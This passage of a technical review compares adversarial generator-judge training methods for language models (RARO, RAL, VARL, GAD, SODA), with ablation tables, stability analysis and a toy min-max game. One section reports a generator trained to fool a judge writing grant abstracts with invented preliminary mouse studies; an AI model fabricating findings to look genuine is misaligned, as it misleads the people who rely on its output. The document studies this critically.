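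The other constant, $\tau_J$, determines when the judge should call a tie. If the judge's best guess is right with probability $p$, naming a winner gives an average reward of $p$, and calling a tie gives $\tau_J$. In mathematics $\tau_J$ is 0.55, so a tie gives a higher average reward whenever the best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. For poems $\tau_J$ is 0.5, so a tie never gives a higher average reward than the best guess.

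In mathematics, a tie gives the generator and the judge 1.15 points in total, while a decided comparison gives them 1. A judge that can't tell the texts apart does best by calling every pair a tie. Every generated text then earns 0.6, so all advantages are zero and the generator stops learning. This is harmless once the generator's texts match the expert's, but it can also happen much earlier.

Both jobs share the weights $\theta$, so one update serves both:

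$$\max_\theta \;\; \lambda_G J_G(\theta) + \lambda_J J_J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J_G$ and $J_J$ are the GRPO objectives for writing and judging. The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_J$ were 1/3 and 2/3 for poems, and 1/9 and 8/9 for the harder mathematics. Half of the judge's comparisons use the generator's latest texts. The other half come from a replay buffer with all its earlier ones, so that the judge doesn't forget old tricks.

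### How the mathematics runs failed without each part

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, using answers without working as the reference texts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one part of RARO removed at a time and measured its accuracy on 635 held-out problems.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
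| Full RARO | 41.3% | Ties settled at about 70% of verdicts after some 150 steps |
| Separate weights for the two jobs | 39.4% | Lower accuracy, with no distinct failure reported |
| No ties | 38.6% | Lower accuracy, with no distinct failure reported |
| Judge sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | The generator's reward varied widely |
| Judge gives no reasoning | 35.9% | The judge called every pair a tie |
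| No replay buffer | 35.4% | The judge's reward swung severely after about 300 steps, then the judge called only ties |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reached 35.7%, so removing either replay or reasoning left joint training no better than fine-tuning. In both cases, the judge ended up calling every comparison a tie. Without reasoning, the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues think that without replay, the generator cycled through patterns the judge had forgotten until the judge broke down.

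The smaller gaps are less certain. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Removing replay or reasoning lowers accuracy by about twice that amount, while removing ties or shared weights lowers it by no more than about 2.7 points. These standard deviations come from resampling the test problems and don't include variation between training runs.

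The exact settings seem to matter less than whether each part is included. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when Cai and colleagues varied $\tau_J$ from 0.52 to 0.60 and $\tau_G$ from 0.2 to 0.6.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 57.5% of the problems, compared with 42.3% after fine-tuning and 66.2% after training with a program that checked the answers. Training with the learned judge therefore achieved much of the checker's improvement over fine-tuning. None of the ablations used poems or stories. A tie is a natural verdict in mathematics because two correct answers are often identical, which is almost never true of two poems.

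### RARO on poems

For the poetry test, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation and kept 256 of them for testing. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each poem, such as a request for free verse about a child's memory of a father leaving. GPT-5 also compared each generated poem with the human one for the same prompt, judging literary quality and how well each followed the prompt. The table shows how often the generated poem won.

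| Generator size | Before training | Fine-tuned on human poems | RARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% |

At the largest size, RARO won about 64 of the 256 comparisons (25%) and fine-tuning won about 15 (6%). Three rounds of DPO that always treated the human poem as the preferred one, much like SPIN, peaked at a 5.1% win rate. RARO's gain is large, although GPT-5 still chose the human poem three times out of four. No human readers compared the poems, so the gain may partly reflect GPT-5's preferences.

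Cai and colleagues also used the finished judge to pick the best of several outputs through a knockout tournament. With 16 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. On poems, the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%. The win rate of the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest, stayed at 25.0%, so at that size the judge's choices among the generator's own poems hardly agreed with GPT-5's.

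The published samples of the judge's reasoning may help explain the difference. On a number puzzle, the judge works through both answers and identifies which one is wrong. When it compares two poems about death and the Titanic, it produces garbled phrases like "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem" before it picks a winner. One poetry sample is weak evidence, but the reasoning that was so useful in mathematics may contribute much less when there is nothing to calculate.

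The rewards of the generator and the judge also kept swinging during training on poems, whereas they stayed stable on both mathematical tasks. The validation score on poems swung too, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues say the swings could reflect several equally valid styles of poetry or a harmful instability. The swings also make the choice of the final checkpoint more important, since stopping a little earlier or later can give a worse model.

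### RAL's separate judge

Bou and colleagues use a simpler judge. It reads the prompt and one text, without the reference text beside it, and answers with a single letter, A for a reference text or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability that the judge gives to A:

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}]\; D_\phi(x, y)$$

The judge learns from labelled examples by ordinary classification, not by reinforcement learning. It produces no reasoning and has no option for ties, but it can give a text a score of 0.5 when the classification is uncertain.

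RAL uses a gate to keep the judge from becoming too accurate for the generator to learn from. The gate keeps a running average of the judge's accuracy and skips the judge's update while the average is above a threshold, usually 75%. In the largest run, each new measurement counted for 5% of the average. If the average is 74.0% and the judge classifies the next batch with 90% accuracy, the average rises to 74.8% and the judge still trains. After another batch at 90%, the average reaches 75.6% and the judge's training pauses. After at most 50 skipped updates, the judge trains anyway so that it keeps adapting to the generator's current output.

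For their hardest task, Bou and colleagues added two ways to steady the game. A replay buffer supplied a third of the judge's examples, half of them older generated texts and half the matching references. They also kept two copies of the judge, one that trained and one that only gave rewards. The reward copy's weights $\bar\phi$ followed the trained weights slowly:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi, \qquad \tau = 0.005$$

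With this value, the reward copy takes about 138 updates to reflect half of a sudden change in the trained judge, so the generator is trained against a judge that changes gradually.

### Judge size on tasks with a hidden checker

A program can check the answers to three of Bou and colleagues' tasks, but they used it only to measure RAL's results, not in training. In the first task, the generator multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, called Countdown-Code, it combines three or four numbers into an expression that equals a target and writes the expression into a small Python file. In the third, it reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is CCO, and gives the chemical formula, which for ethanol is C2H6O.

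The generator stayed the same within each task while the size of the judge varied. The table gives scores on held-out problems, with 1 being a perfect score. In Countdown-Code, a readable but wrong answer earns 0.2 points.

| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
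| Reward from the checker | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, judge as large as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge reported | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

Larger judges led to better generators in all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse, and only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges produced a generator nearly as good as one trained with the checker. The largest judge there had about 19 times as many parameters as the generator.

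For multiplication and Countdown-Code, the results with the largest judge are too close to those with the checker to show that RAL is better. The RAL runs also trained for longer than the checker runs. RAL's advantage is clearer on chemical formulas, and Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge can score wrong answers differently. If the correct answer is ethanol, a checker gives both C2H5O and C9H2 zero, but a judge can give C2H5O a higher score because it is closer. When every answer in a group is wrong, the checker gives them all the same reward and the generator learns nothing, while a judge may still rank them. Even so, plain fine-tuning on the reference formulas did much better on this task than any form of reinforcement learning.

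In these tasks, recognizing a reference answer is nearly the same as recognizing a correct one, because every reference answer is right and most early generated ones are wrong. The best way to recognize a reference product is to multiply the numbers. The judges' instructions also helped, because they included the rules for a valid Countdown solution and the fact that the multiplication references were exact products. These experiments show that a large judge can find a rule that exists, but learning a standard of taste is a different problem. A reference story may be worse than a generated one, and no short instruction defines a good story.

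### Grant abstracts

Bou and colleagues also tested RAL on writing that no program can check. The generator received the title of a US National Institutes of Health research grant and wrote an abstract for the proposal. The reference texts were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 financial year. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion.

After training, the generated abstracts were tested on five language models and a group of human scientists who held or were working towards a biomedical doctorate. In each comparison, they saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which they mistakenly picked the real one, and random guessing would give 50%.

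| Author of the generated abstracts | Five language models | Human scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | At most 4% | 44% |
| Generator after RAL | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The language models, including ones that had not served as the judge in training, became much worse at spotting the generator's abstracts. The generator had therefore probably learned more than the weaknesses of its own judge. A model fine-tuned on the real abstracts fooled the language models only 4% of the time.

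The human result is less striking. The 55% rate has a margin of error of 9 points, so it's consistent with guessing. The generator had already reached 44% before training, more than any of the three leading models. If that figure is about as uncertain, the rise of 11 points could be chance. The scientists evidently found it hard to identify the generator's abstracts even before training, and most of what RAL removed may have been traces that language models detect but people miss.

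An abstract can also pass as real without being good. Bou and colleagues report that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments that tested alternative explanations. But the generator had only a title to work from, so it had to make up the findings. One abstract that fooled all five language models describes invented "preliminary studies" in mice, in which a new kidney treatment worked better than an existing drug candidate. Such invention is normal in fiction but a fault in a grant proposal, and in both cases the judge rewards only how genuine the text looks.

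Training did not fully stabilize. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts kept falling and recovering, and the fooling rate also rose and fell between checkpoints. Replay seems to have worked, since the judge's accuracy on older abstracts stayed high. Bou and colleagues list stability among their unsolved problems.

### Where RARO and RAL disagree

The table compares RARO's settings for poems with RAL's for grant abstracts.

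| | RARO | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model, up to 7 billion parameters, in both roles | Generator with 32 billion parameters, judge with 235 billion |
| What the judge sees | A generated text and the reference text | One text |
| What the judge produces | Reasoning, then a winner or a tie | One letter, whose probability is the reward |
| Balance between the two | Fixed weights of 1/3 for writing and 2/3 for judging | The judge skips updates while its average accuracy is above 75% |
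| Older texts in the judge's training | Half of the comparisons, from the entire run | A third of the examples, from the last 500 batches |

The results differ most on whether the judge needs to reason. The judge in Cai and colleagues' RARO was useless without reasoning, while the one in Bou and colleagues' RAL never reasons and can still match a checker. Model size probably explains part of the difference. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly verify a difficult mathematics answer in a single step, whereas a much larger one can verify a product or a simple expression. The option of calling a tie may matter too. RARO's judge could choose it when it couldn't tell the answers apart, which stopped the generator from learning. RAL's judge has no such option.

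RARO and RAL also differ on whether the judge needs to see the reference text. RARO scored 4.4 points lower without the comparison, apparently mainly because the rewards became noisy. Its single-text judge labelled each text "expert" or "generated", for a reward of 1 or 0. Two equally convincing texts, each with a 50% chance of passing, could therefore receive opposite rewards. RAL uses the probability itself as the reward, so both texts would receive 0.5. This removes the noise without a second text or a tie verdict. Judging one text at a time also suits stories, because two good stories for the same prompt may have little in common.

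The evidence favours neither shared weights nor separate models for the generator and judge. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, did slightly better with shared weights, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they don't report testing a judge larger than the generator. In Bou and colleagues' tests, the most reliable improvement came from using a larger judge, which requires separate models. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison of the two methods. Bou and colleagues did not include RARO among their baselines, and the two groups used different tasks and model families.

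Training a second model also takes computing time. RARO limits the increase by sharing weights and updates between its two roles. A training step took 310 seconds on the number puzzle, compared with 270 seconds for training with a checker on the same hardware, an increase of 15%. On DeepMath it took 330 seconds instead of 250, an increase of 32%. But RARO also needed more steps, since the judge had to learn what to reward. RAL's judge saves time by writing only one letter, though for the grant abstracts it had about seven times as many parameters as the generator, and all of them needed training. The judge isn't needed after training, so it adds no computation when the finished generator is run.

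### A jointly trained story writer

Damani and colleagues appear to have published the only run so far that trains a judge together with a fiction generator. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 25,000 popular Reddit stories. Their method, VARL, uses the co-trained judge's probability as the reward for a story, but only if a frozen language-model judge prefers that story to the human one.

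To keep joint training stable, they paused the judge's training whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%. They also used two equally weighted replay buffers, one with the most recent stories and one with a random selection from the entire run. The judge trained only on generated stories that had passed the frozen judge's test, since its score has no effect on stories that fail.

The co-trained judge reads a summary of each story instead of the full text. Another language model writes the summary under five headings, including plot, characters and style, with at most three sentences for each. When Damani and colleagues gave the judge the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the generator's stories then swung widely up and down, and fewer of them beat the human stories. Summaries prevented this, but they also hide the wording, so the judge might learn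 that a story's imagery is rich but can't reward one good sentence over another.

The frozen judge seems to account for most of the rise in the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training with the frozen judge alone led to a slightly higher win rate than training with both, while training with the co-trained judge alone improved it only marginally. The co-trained judge kept the stories closer to the human ones in tone and style. As in the poetry test, a language model evaluated the stories, here GPT-5.5 on 200 prompts.

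This supports joint training less strongly than the poems do, because the poems' only reward came from the co-trained judge. Damani and colleagues also limited their stories to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. No one seems to have published results from training a generator and a judge together on longer fiction, or from asking human readers whether the resulting stories were better.

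## Oscillation and stalled training

In joint training, each update can make the generator better at fooling the current judge, and the judge better at detecting the current generator's output, without improving the stories. Each model adapts to an opponent that is about to change. This may explain some of the swings in RARO's poetry run and in RAL's run on grant abstracts. Even a game with only two numbers can produce the same pattern.

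### A game that circles its solution

One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large:

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

Let $x$ be how much more often the generator ends a story with a one-line paragraph than the reference authors do, and let $y$ be the judge's penalty for such endings. The solution is (0, 0), where the generator uses these endings as often as the authors and the judge ignores them. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

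$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and training starts at (1, 0), where the generator overuses the endings and the judge doesn't yet penalize them. The penalty rises, so the generator writes fewer of these endings. After about 16 steps it uses them at the right rate, but the penalty is close to its peak, so the generator keeps cutting back. Once the endings are too rare, the penalty falls and turns into a bonus, and the generator starts to overuse them again. A full cycle takes about 63 steps.

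The laps also get wider. Squaring the two updates and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step, reaching about 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to show that the oscillation does not come from random noise, since both players follow exact gradients. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With steps of 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to move as far as the first 100 did, and the distance from the solution is then 1.05 instead of 1.64.

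Alternating updates stop the growth. The generator moves first, and the judge then responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ now stays constant, so the distance from the solution stays between 0.98 and 1.03 and the players never reach it. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), alternating updates are widely used in GAN training, although much of the theory concerns simultaneous ones.

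Averaging all positions helps if the path stays bounded. With alternating updates, the average is 0.19 from the solution after 100 steps and at most about 0.02 after 1,000. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the error shrinks at this rate, in proportion to 1/T after T steps, in a wider class of games, provided every option has some probability at equilibrium. With simultaneous updates, the average is 0.26 from the solution after 100 steps but about 1.4 after 1,000, because the later laps are much larger.

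Another remedy, extrapolation, brings the players to the solution without averaging. Each player calculates where both would be after an ordinary step, then updates from its original position using the gradient at that future point. In the $xy$ game, this reduces the distance to the solution to about 0.61 after 100 steps. A language generator would have to write a second batch of texts and submit it to the judge for each update, although Gidel and colleagues also describe a version that reuses the previous gradient. They report improvements of 4 to 6% on two standard measures of image quality with these techniques, but did not test them on text.

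### What the toy game leaves out

The $xy$ game has no penalty for moving away from a starting point, whereas most language model runs have a KL penalty. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$ for the generator makes the simultaneous path spiral inwards whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\eta$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 0.5% per step on average. This penalty pulls towards the solution, but a real KL penalty pulls towards the starting model, so it can stabilise a run and still prevent the generator from reaching its target.

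The game also cannot represent forgetting, because the judge is a single number. Training the judge partly on old values of $x$, as a replay buffer would, makes things worse in the $xy$ game, since the judge then responds even later to the generator's changes and the path spirals outwards. But a real judge has to detect many different faults at once, and old examples can keep it from forgetting one while it learns another.

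Finally, $x$ and $y$ return to exactly the same values, but a language model may improve its grammar or plotting while its rate of one-line endings rises and falls. The game between the model and its judge may also have no stable solution, as Gidel and colleagues point out for GANs built from neural networks. The circling in the $xy$ game also differs from a preference cycle among tense, comic and lyrical stories, since the correct rate of one-line endings in the $xy$ game never changes and the players circle only because of how they learn.

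### Three causes and their traces in the logs

A training log normally records the judge's accuracy and the generator's rewards. Researchers can tell apart the common causes of oscillation and stalled training if they also test the judge from time to time on a fixed set of old generated texts.

| Cause | Accuracy on new texts | Accuracy on old texts | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge too strong | Near 100% | Near 100% | Probabilities close to zero, with tiny differences within a group |
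| Judge forgets | Rises and falls | Drops when the judge adapts to newer texts | Wide swings as old habits return to the texts |
| Judge near chance | About 50% | Also about 50%, unless the generator has caught up with the references | Different results when the judge scores the same text again |

When the judge is too strong, it identifies every text the generator writes as machine-made and gives it almost no reward. In SeqGAN, such tiny rewards barely changed the generator. GRPO has the opposite problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The logged updates then look normal, though they may reflect noise in the judge's scores.

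*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into a true part and an error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. Suppose the true quality of the texts in a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's error has one of 0.03. The error then accounts for 90% of the variance in the rewards. GRPO divides by the total standard deviation, about 0.032, which makes these mostly random differences about 32 times larger. In a test with a learned judge, removing the division improved both the win rates on two chat benchmarks and the variety of the replies. It had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same magnification with generated images and calls the result an "illusory advantage".

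*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two texts per prompt, the division removes the size of the difference between their rewards and leaves only its sign. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend lists of items, with rewards based on how many people had named an item. Under GRPO's scaling, a single vote out of 40 could count as much as a unanimous choice. One model diverged, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model, trained with a control on length, learned normally, and the scaling helped it.

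If the judge forgets how to detect an old trick, the generator can reuse it. Suppose the generator first writes stories that end in a dream, then switches to stories that end in a letter. A judge that trains only on the latest texts gets no more practice at detecting dream endings, so the generator can return to them and the judge must learn to detect them again. Cai and colleagues gave this explanation for why RARO failed without its replay buffer.

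When the judge's accuracy is near chance, its rewards are mostly noise. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, tested purely random rewards in PasoDoble, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another solves them. After preliminary fine-tuning, a 1.7-billion-parameter solver answered 24.6% of questions correctly, averaged over six benchmarks. Normal training raised this to 38.3%, while training with a coin flip in place of the check on each answer lowered it to 0.75%. Random rewards don't consistently favour any behaviour, but every update still changes the weights, so the model loses abilities it had before.

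In another version, answers in the wrong format always received zero and all others received a random reward. The solver then reached 32.2%, worse than with real rewards but still better than before. This one reliable rule was evidently enough to prevent the collapse. A weak story judge is rarely this random, since it can usually at least recognize broken sentences.

An accuracy of about 50% can also mean that the generator's texts match the references. Testing the judge on the generator's early texts helps to distinguish this from a failure of the judge. If the judge still detects the early texts but not the latest ones, the generator has probably improved. If it detects neither, the judge has failed.

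### Sawtooth curves and divergence

Some oscillation is normal in joint training. When the judge learns to spot a new fault, the generator's average reward drops. The generator then corrects the fault, and the reward climbs until the judge learns to spot another. This gives the reward curve a sawtooth shape. A rule that pauses the judge whenever it gets too accurate can produce the same shape, because the generator's reward rises during each pause.

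Such a curve is harmless if the swings stay about the same size and an outside measure keeps rising or holds steady. For example, the accuracy of PasoDoble's solver on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 44.5% to about 63% in the first 120 steps, then moved between 61% and 67%, peaking at step 360. If the swings are steady but no outside measure improves, the run has probably stalled, like the alternating players who circle the solution at a constant distance.

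In a diverging run the swings widen, as in the simultaneous $xy$ game, where each lap is about 37% larger than the last. The KL divergence may also rise at an accelerating rate, as it did in the recommendation run, where it went from 0.6 to 47. Reward curves alone can't show whether a run is diverging, because the judge that produces the rewards is changing too.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

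Distillation means training a small model, the student, to write like a larger one, the teacher. The usual method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's texts. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed an adversarial version called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). It uses only the teacher's finished texts, so it works even when the teacher is a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. Other researchers have since rerun GAD or published alternatives, and both groups criticize its stability.

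The teacher was GPT-5-Chat. Its answers to about 200,000 user requests from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chat conversations, served as the reference texts. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each student's judge started with the same weights as the student, plus an output layer that turned a reply into one score.

GAD begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data. The student learns to imitate the teacher's replies, and the judge learns to score those replies above the student's, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Two passes of joint training follow. The student writes eight replies to each request, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the student using the scores as rewards. The judge then trains on the same eight replies, each paired with the teacher's. Because the reward is the raw score, not a probability, it doesn't flatten out near zero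 when the judge is confident.

GPT-4o rated each student's replies and its own from 1 to 10. The table shows the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7. All results are for new requests from LMSYS-Chat.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's replies | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
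| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The differences are small on this scale. If GPT-4o gave its own reply 8 points, a rise from 49.2 to 50.8 would mean that the student's score rose from about 7.7 to 8.3 points. On three other sets of requests, GAD also beat fine-tuning for every student, and fine-tuning sometimes lowered the scores. Human evaluators preferred GAD's replies more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

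Two details of the evaluation probably favour GAD. Ye and colleagues saved the student every 50 steps and reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable reply length. If the scores fluctuate during training, choosing the peak makes the method look better and steadier than it is. GAD's replies were also longer, and language models that rate replies often prefer longer ones. The 7-billion-parameter student's replies averaged 414 tokens with GAD, compared with 320 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher.

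Ye and colleagues removed each half of the warm-up separately for the 7-billion-parameter student:

| Version | LMSYS-Chat | Average of the other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the judge | 49.0 | 47.7 |

When the student had no warm-up, its early replies were so unlike the teacher's that the judge could easily tell them apart, which Ye and colleagues think weakened the training. When the judge had no warm-up, it could not give useful feedback to a student that had already trained, and the student ended up slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. The first failure corresponds to a judge that is too strong, and the second to one that performs near chance. Both failures are mild, and the figures don't show how much the results would vary if the same version were trained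 again.

Making the judge larger than the student lowered the student's score, from 48.9 to 47.8 for a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 50.8 to 50.5 for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models should be balanced. In RAL, however, the largest judges gave the best results. RAL limits the judge's accuracy by pausing its updates, so a large judge may supply more knowledge without getting too far ahead of the generator. The tasks also differ, since a large judge can check a multiplication but has no comparable rule for judging a chat reply.

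The comparison with a frozen judge is the best evidence for training the student and judge together. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student, trained a judge on its replies for two passes, then froze the judge. After about 300 steps against this judge, the student wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Replies did not grow like this in GAD's roughly 1,600 steps of joint training. GAD's judge kept training on the student's new replies, so it could learn that a long reply was not necessarily the teacher's.

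### Which replies should train the judge

GAD's judge trains only on the student's latest replies. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, argue that this makes the reward unstable, because its definition changes with every update of the student. As for any judge trained on origin labels, the ideal score of a reply is the logarithm of $p_{\text{teacher}}/q$, where $q$ is the distribution of the student replies that the judge trains on. GAD uses the current student for $q$. Ma and colleagues mix in earlier replies:

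$$q = (1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{now}} + \rho\,\pi_{\text{past}}$$

In their example, the teacher gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal judge then scores A 2.77 points above B. If earlier versions of the student gave each reply half the time and $\rho$ is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but a temporary shift in how often the student gives each reply has less effect on the score. With only two kinds of reply, however, GRPO's scaling would cancel the difference between the two gaps. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the older replies matter only if they change the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group.

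Older replies can also bias the judge, because part of its training still goes to mistakes the student no longer makes. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture makes the judge's scores more accurate if the reduction in random error outweighs this bias, but they assume that condition and don't measure it.

Their method stores each student reply with its request and the teacher's reply. Half of each judge batch comes from this store and half from the latest replies, so the judge trains on no more examples than in GAD. The student trains only on its new replies. The store holds 4,096 comparisons, which cover only the last 16 steps of a run with 748 joint updates. It can smooth the judge's training over a short period, but it can't supply examples of a trick from 200 steps ago. RARO's buffer is better suited to that because it holds texts from the entire run.

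Ma and colleagues trained two students with GAD and with their own method, three times each, starting both methods from the same warmed-up models. Three language models not used in training rated the replies. The table shows average ratings over four sets of requests, on the same scale as before, where 50 means equal to a reference reply.

| Student and evaluator | Before training | Fine-tuned | GAD | With stored replies |
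|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, rated by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 7B, rated by Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 7B, rated by Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 8B, rated by Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B, rated by Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B, rated by Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The stored replies raised every average by 1 to 2 points and improved scores on each of the four sets. All three evaluators rated the same replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, and no human readers took part. The table is also an independent check on GAD, which beat fine-tuning in all six averages. For the Qwen student, however, the advantage ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the evaluator.

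The claim that GAD's judge is unstable rests on one run of each method. In GAD, the judge preferred the teacher's reply to the student's new one 89.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points over the run. Its accuracy fell below 50% in 6 of the 748 measurements, with a low of 41.4%. With stored replies, the standard deviation was 6.8 points, and accuracy fell below 50% once. Training was smoother with the store, but GAD's judge was already above chance in more than 99% of measurements, and its swings looked more like a sawtooth pattern than divergence.

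### SODA

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, make a stronger criticism. They describe GAD's instability as severe, and propose to drop the judge and the joint game altogether. SODA has three steps:

1. The untrained student writes one reply to each request, and these replies stay fixed from then on.
2. The student learns to imitate the teacher's replies by ordinary fine-tuning.
3. The student trains with DPO to prefer the teacher's reply to its own original one.

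This closely resembles the first round of SPIN, except that the losing replies come from the student before fine-tuning. Like SPIN, it assumes that the reference is always better. Chen and colleagues expect this assumption to hold for small students of a leading model but to become less reliable as students get larger. The assumption would also fail for a story generator that wrote nearly as well as its reference authors.

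On LMSYS-Chat, SODA scored 49.2 and 51.5 with the two smaller Qwen students and 49.1 and 51.8 with the Llama students, slightly higher than GAD each time. Across four students and four sets of requests, it beat GAD 14 times, tied once and lost once, with an average lead of 0.9 points. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, SODA trained in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD on the same number of processors, and used 36.6 GB of memory per processor, compared with 50.4 GB.

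SODA's savings are large because it trains no judge and generates no text during training. Its lead in quality is less certain. The GAD scores come from the original paper, whose student models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.8, while SODA's always chose the most likely token. SODA's evaluation also averaged GPT-4o's ratings over both orders of the replies. Either difference could shift the scores by about as much as SODA's lead. The safest reading is that SODA did about as well as GAD in a tenth of the training time.

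The case for severe instability is weaker. Chen and colleagues argue from general risks of adversarial training, such as the judge becoming too strong. These risks are real, and the warm-up tests show that GAD depends on a reasonable starting balance. But Ye and colleagues report stable training, and the scores from the rerun by Ma and colleagues show no sign of a collapse. GAD appears to need a lot of compute and to be somewhat noisy, but no published result shows it diverging under its recommended settings.

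SODA also tested which losing replies are best to learn from. When these came from a different model instead of the student itself, the scores of the two 3-billion-parameter students fell from 49.2 and 49.1 to 48.0 and 48.2. Deliberately bad replies written by GPT-4o-mini worked even less well. A student therefore seems to learn more from its own mistakes than from another model's.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the original replies with new ones after 100 steps of training, however, the scores fell to 48.5 and 48.1, and after 200 steps to 47.8 and 47.4. They suggest that the training signal weakened because the student's newer replies were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Even when two replies are similar, DPO still lowers the probability of the one labelled as the loser. GAD's judge can instead give them similar scores, which may be why GAD can learn from fresh replies throughout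 training. The best age for the examples thus depends on how the method uses them, so the finding for SODA doesn't contradict the one for stored replies.

### Evidence for the remedies

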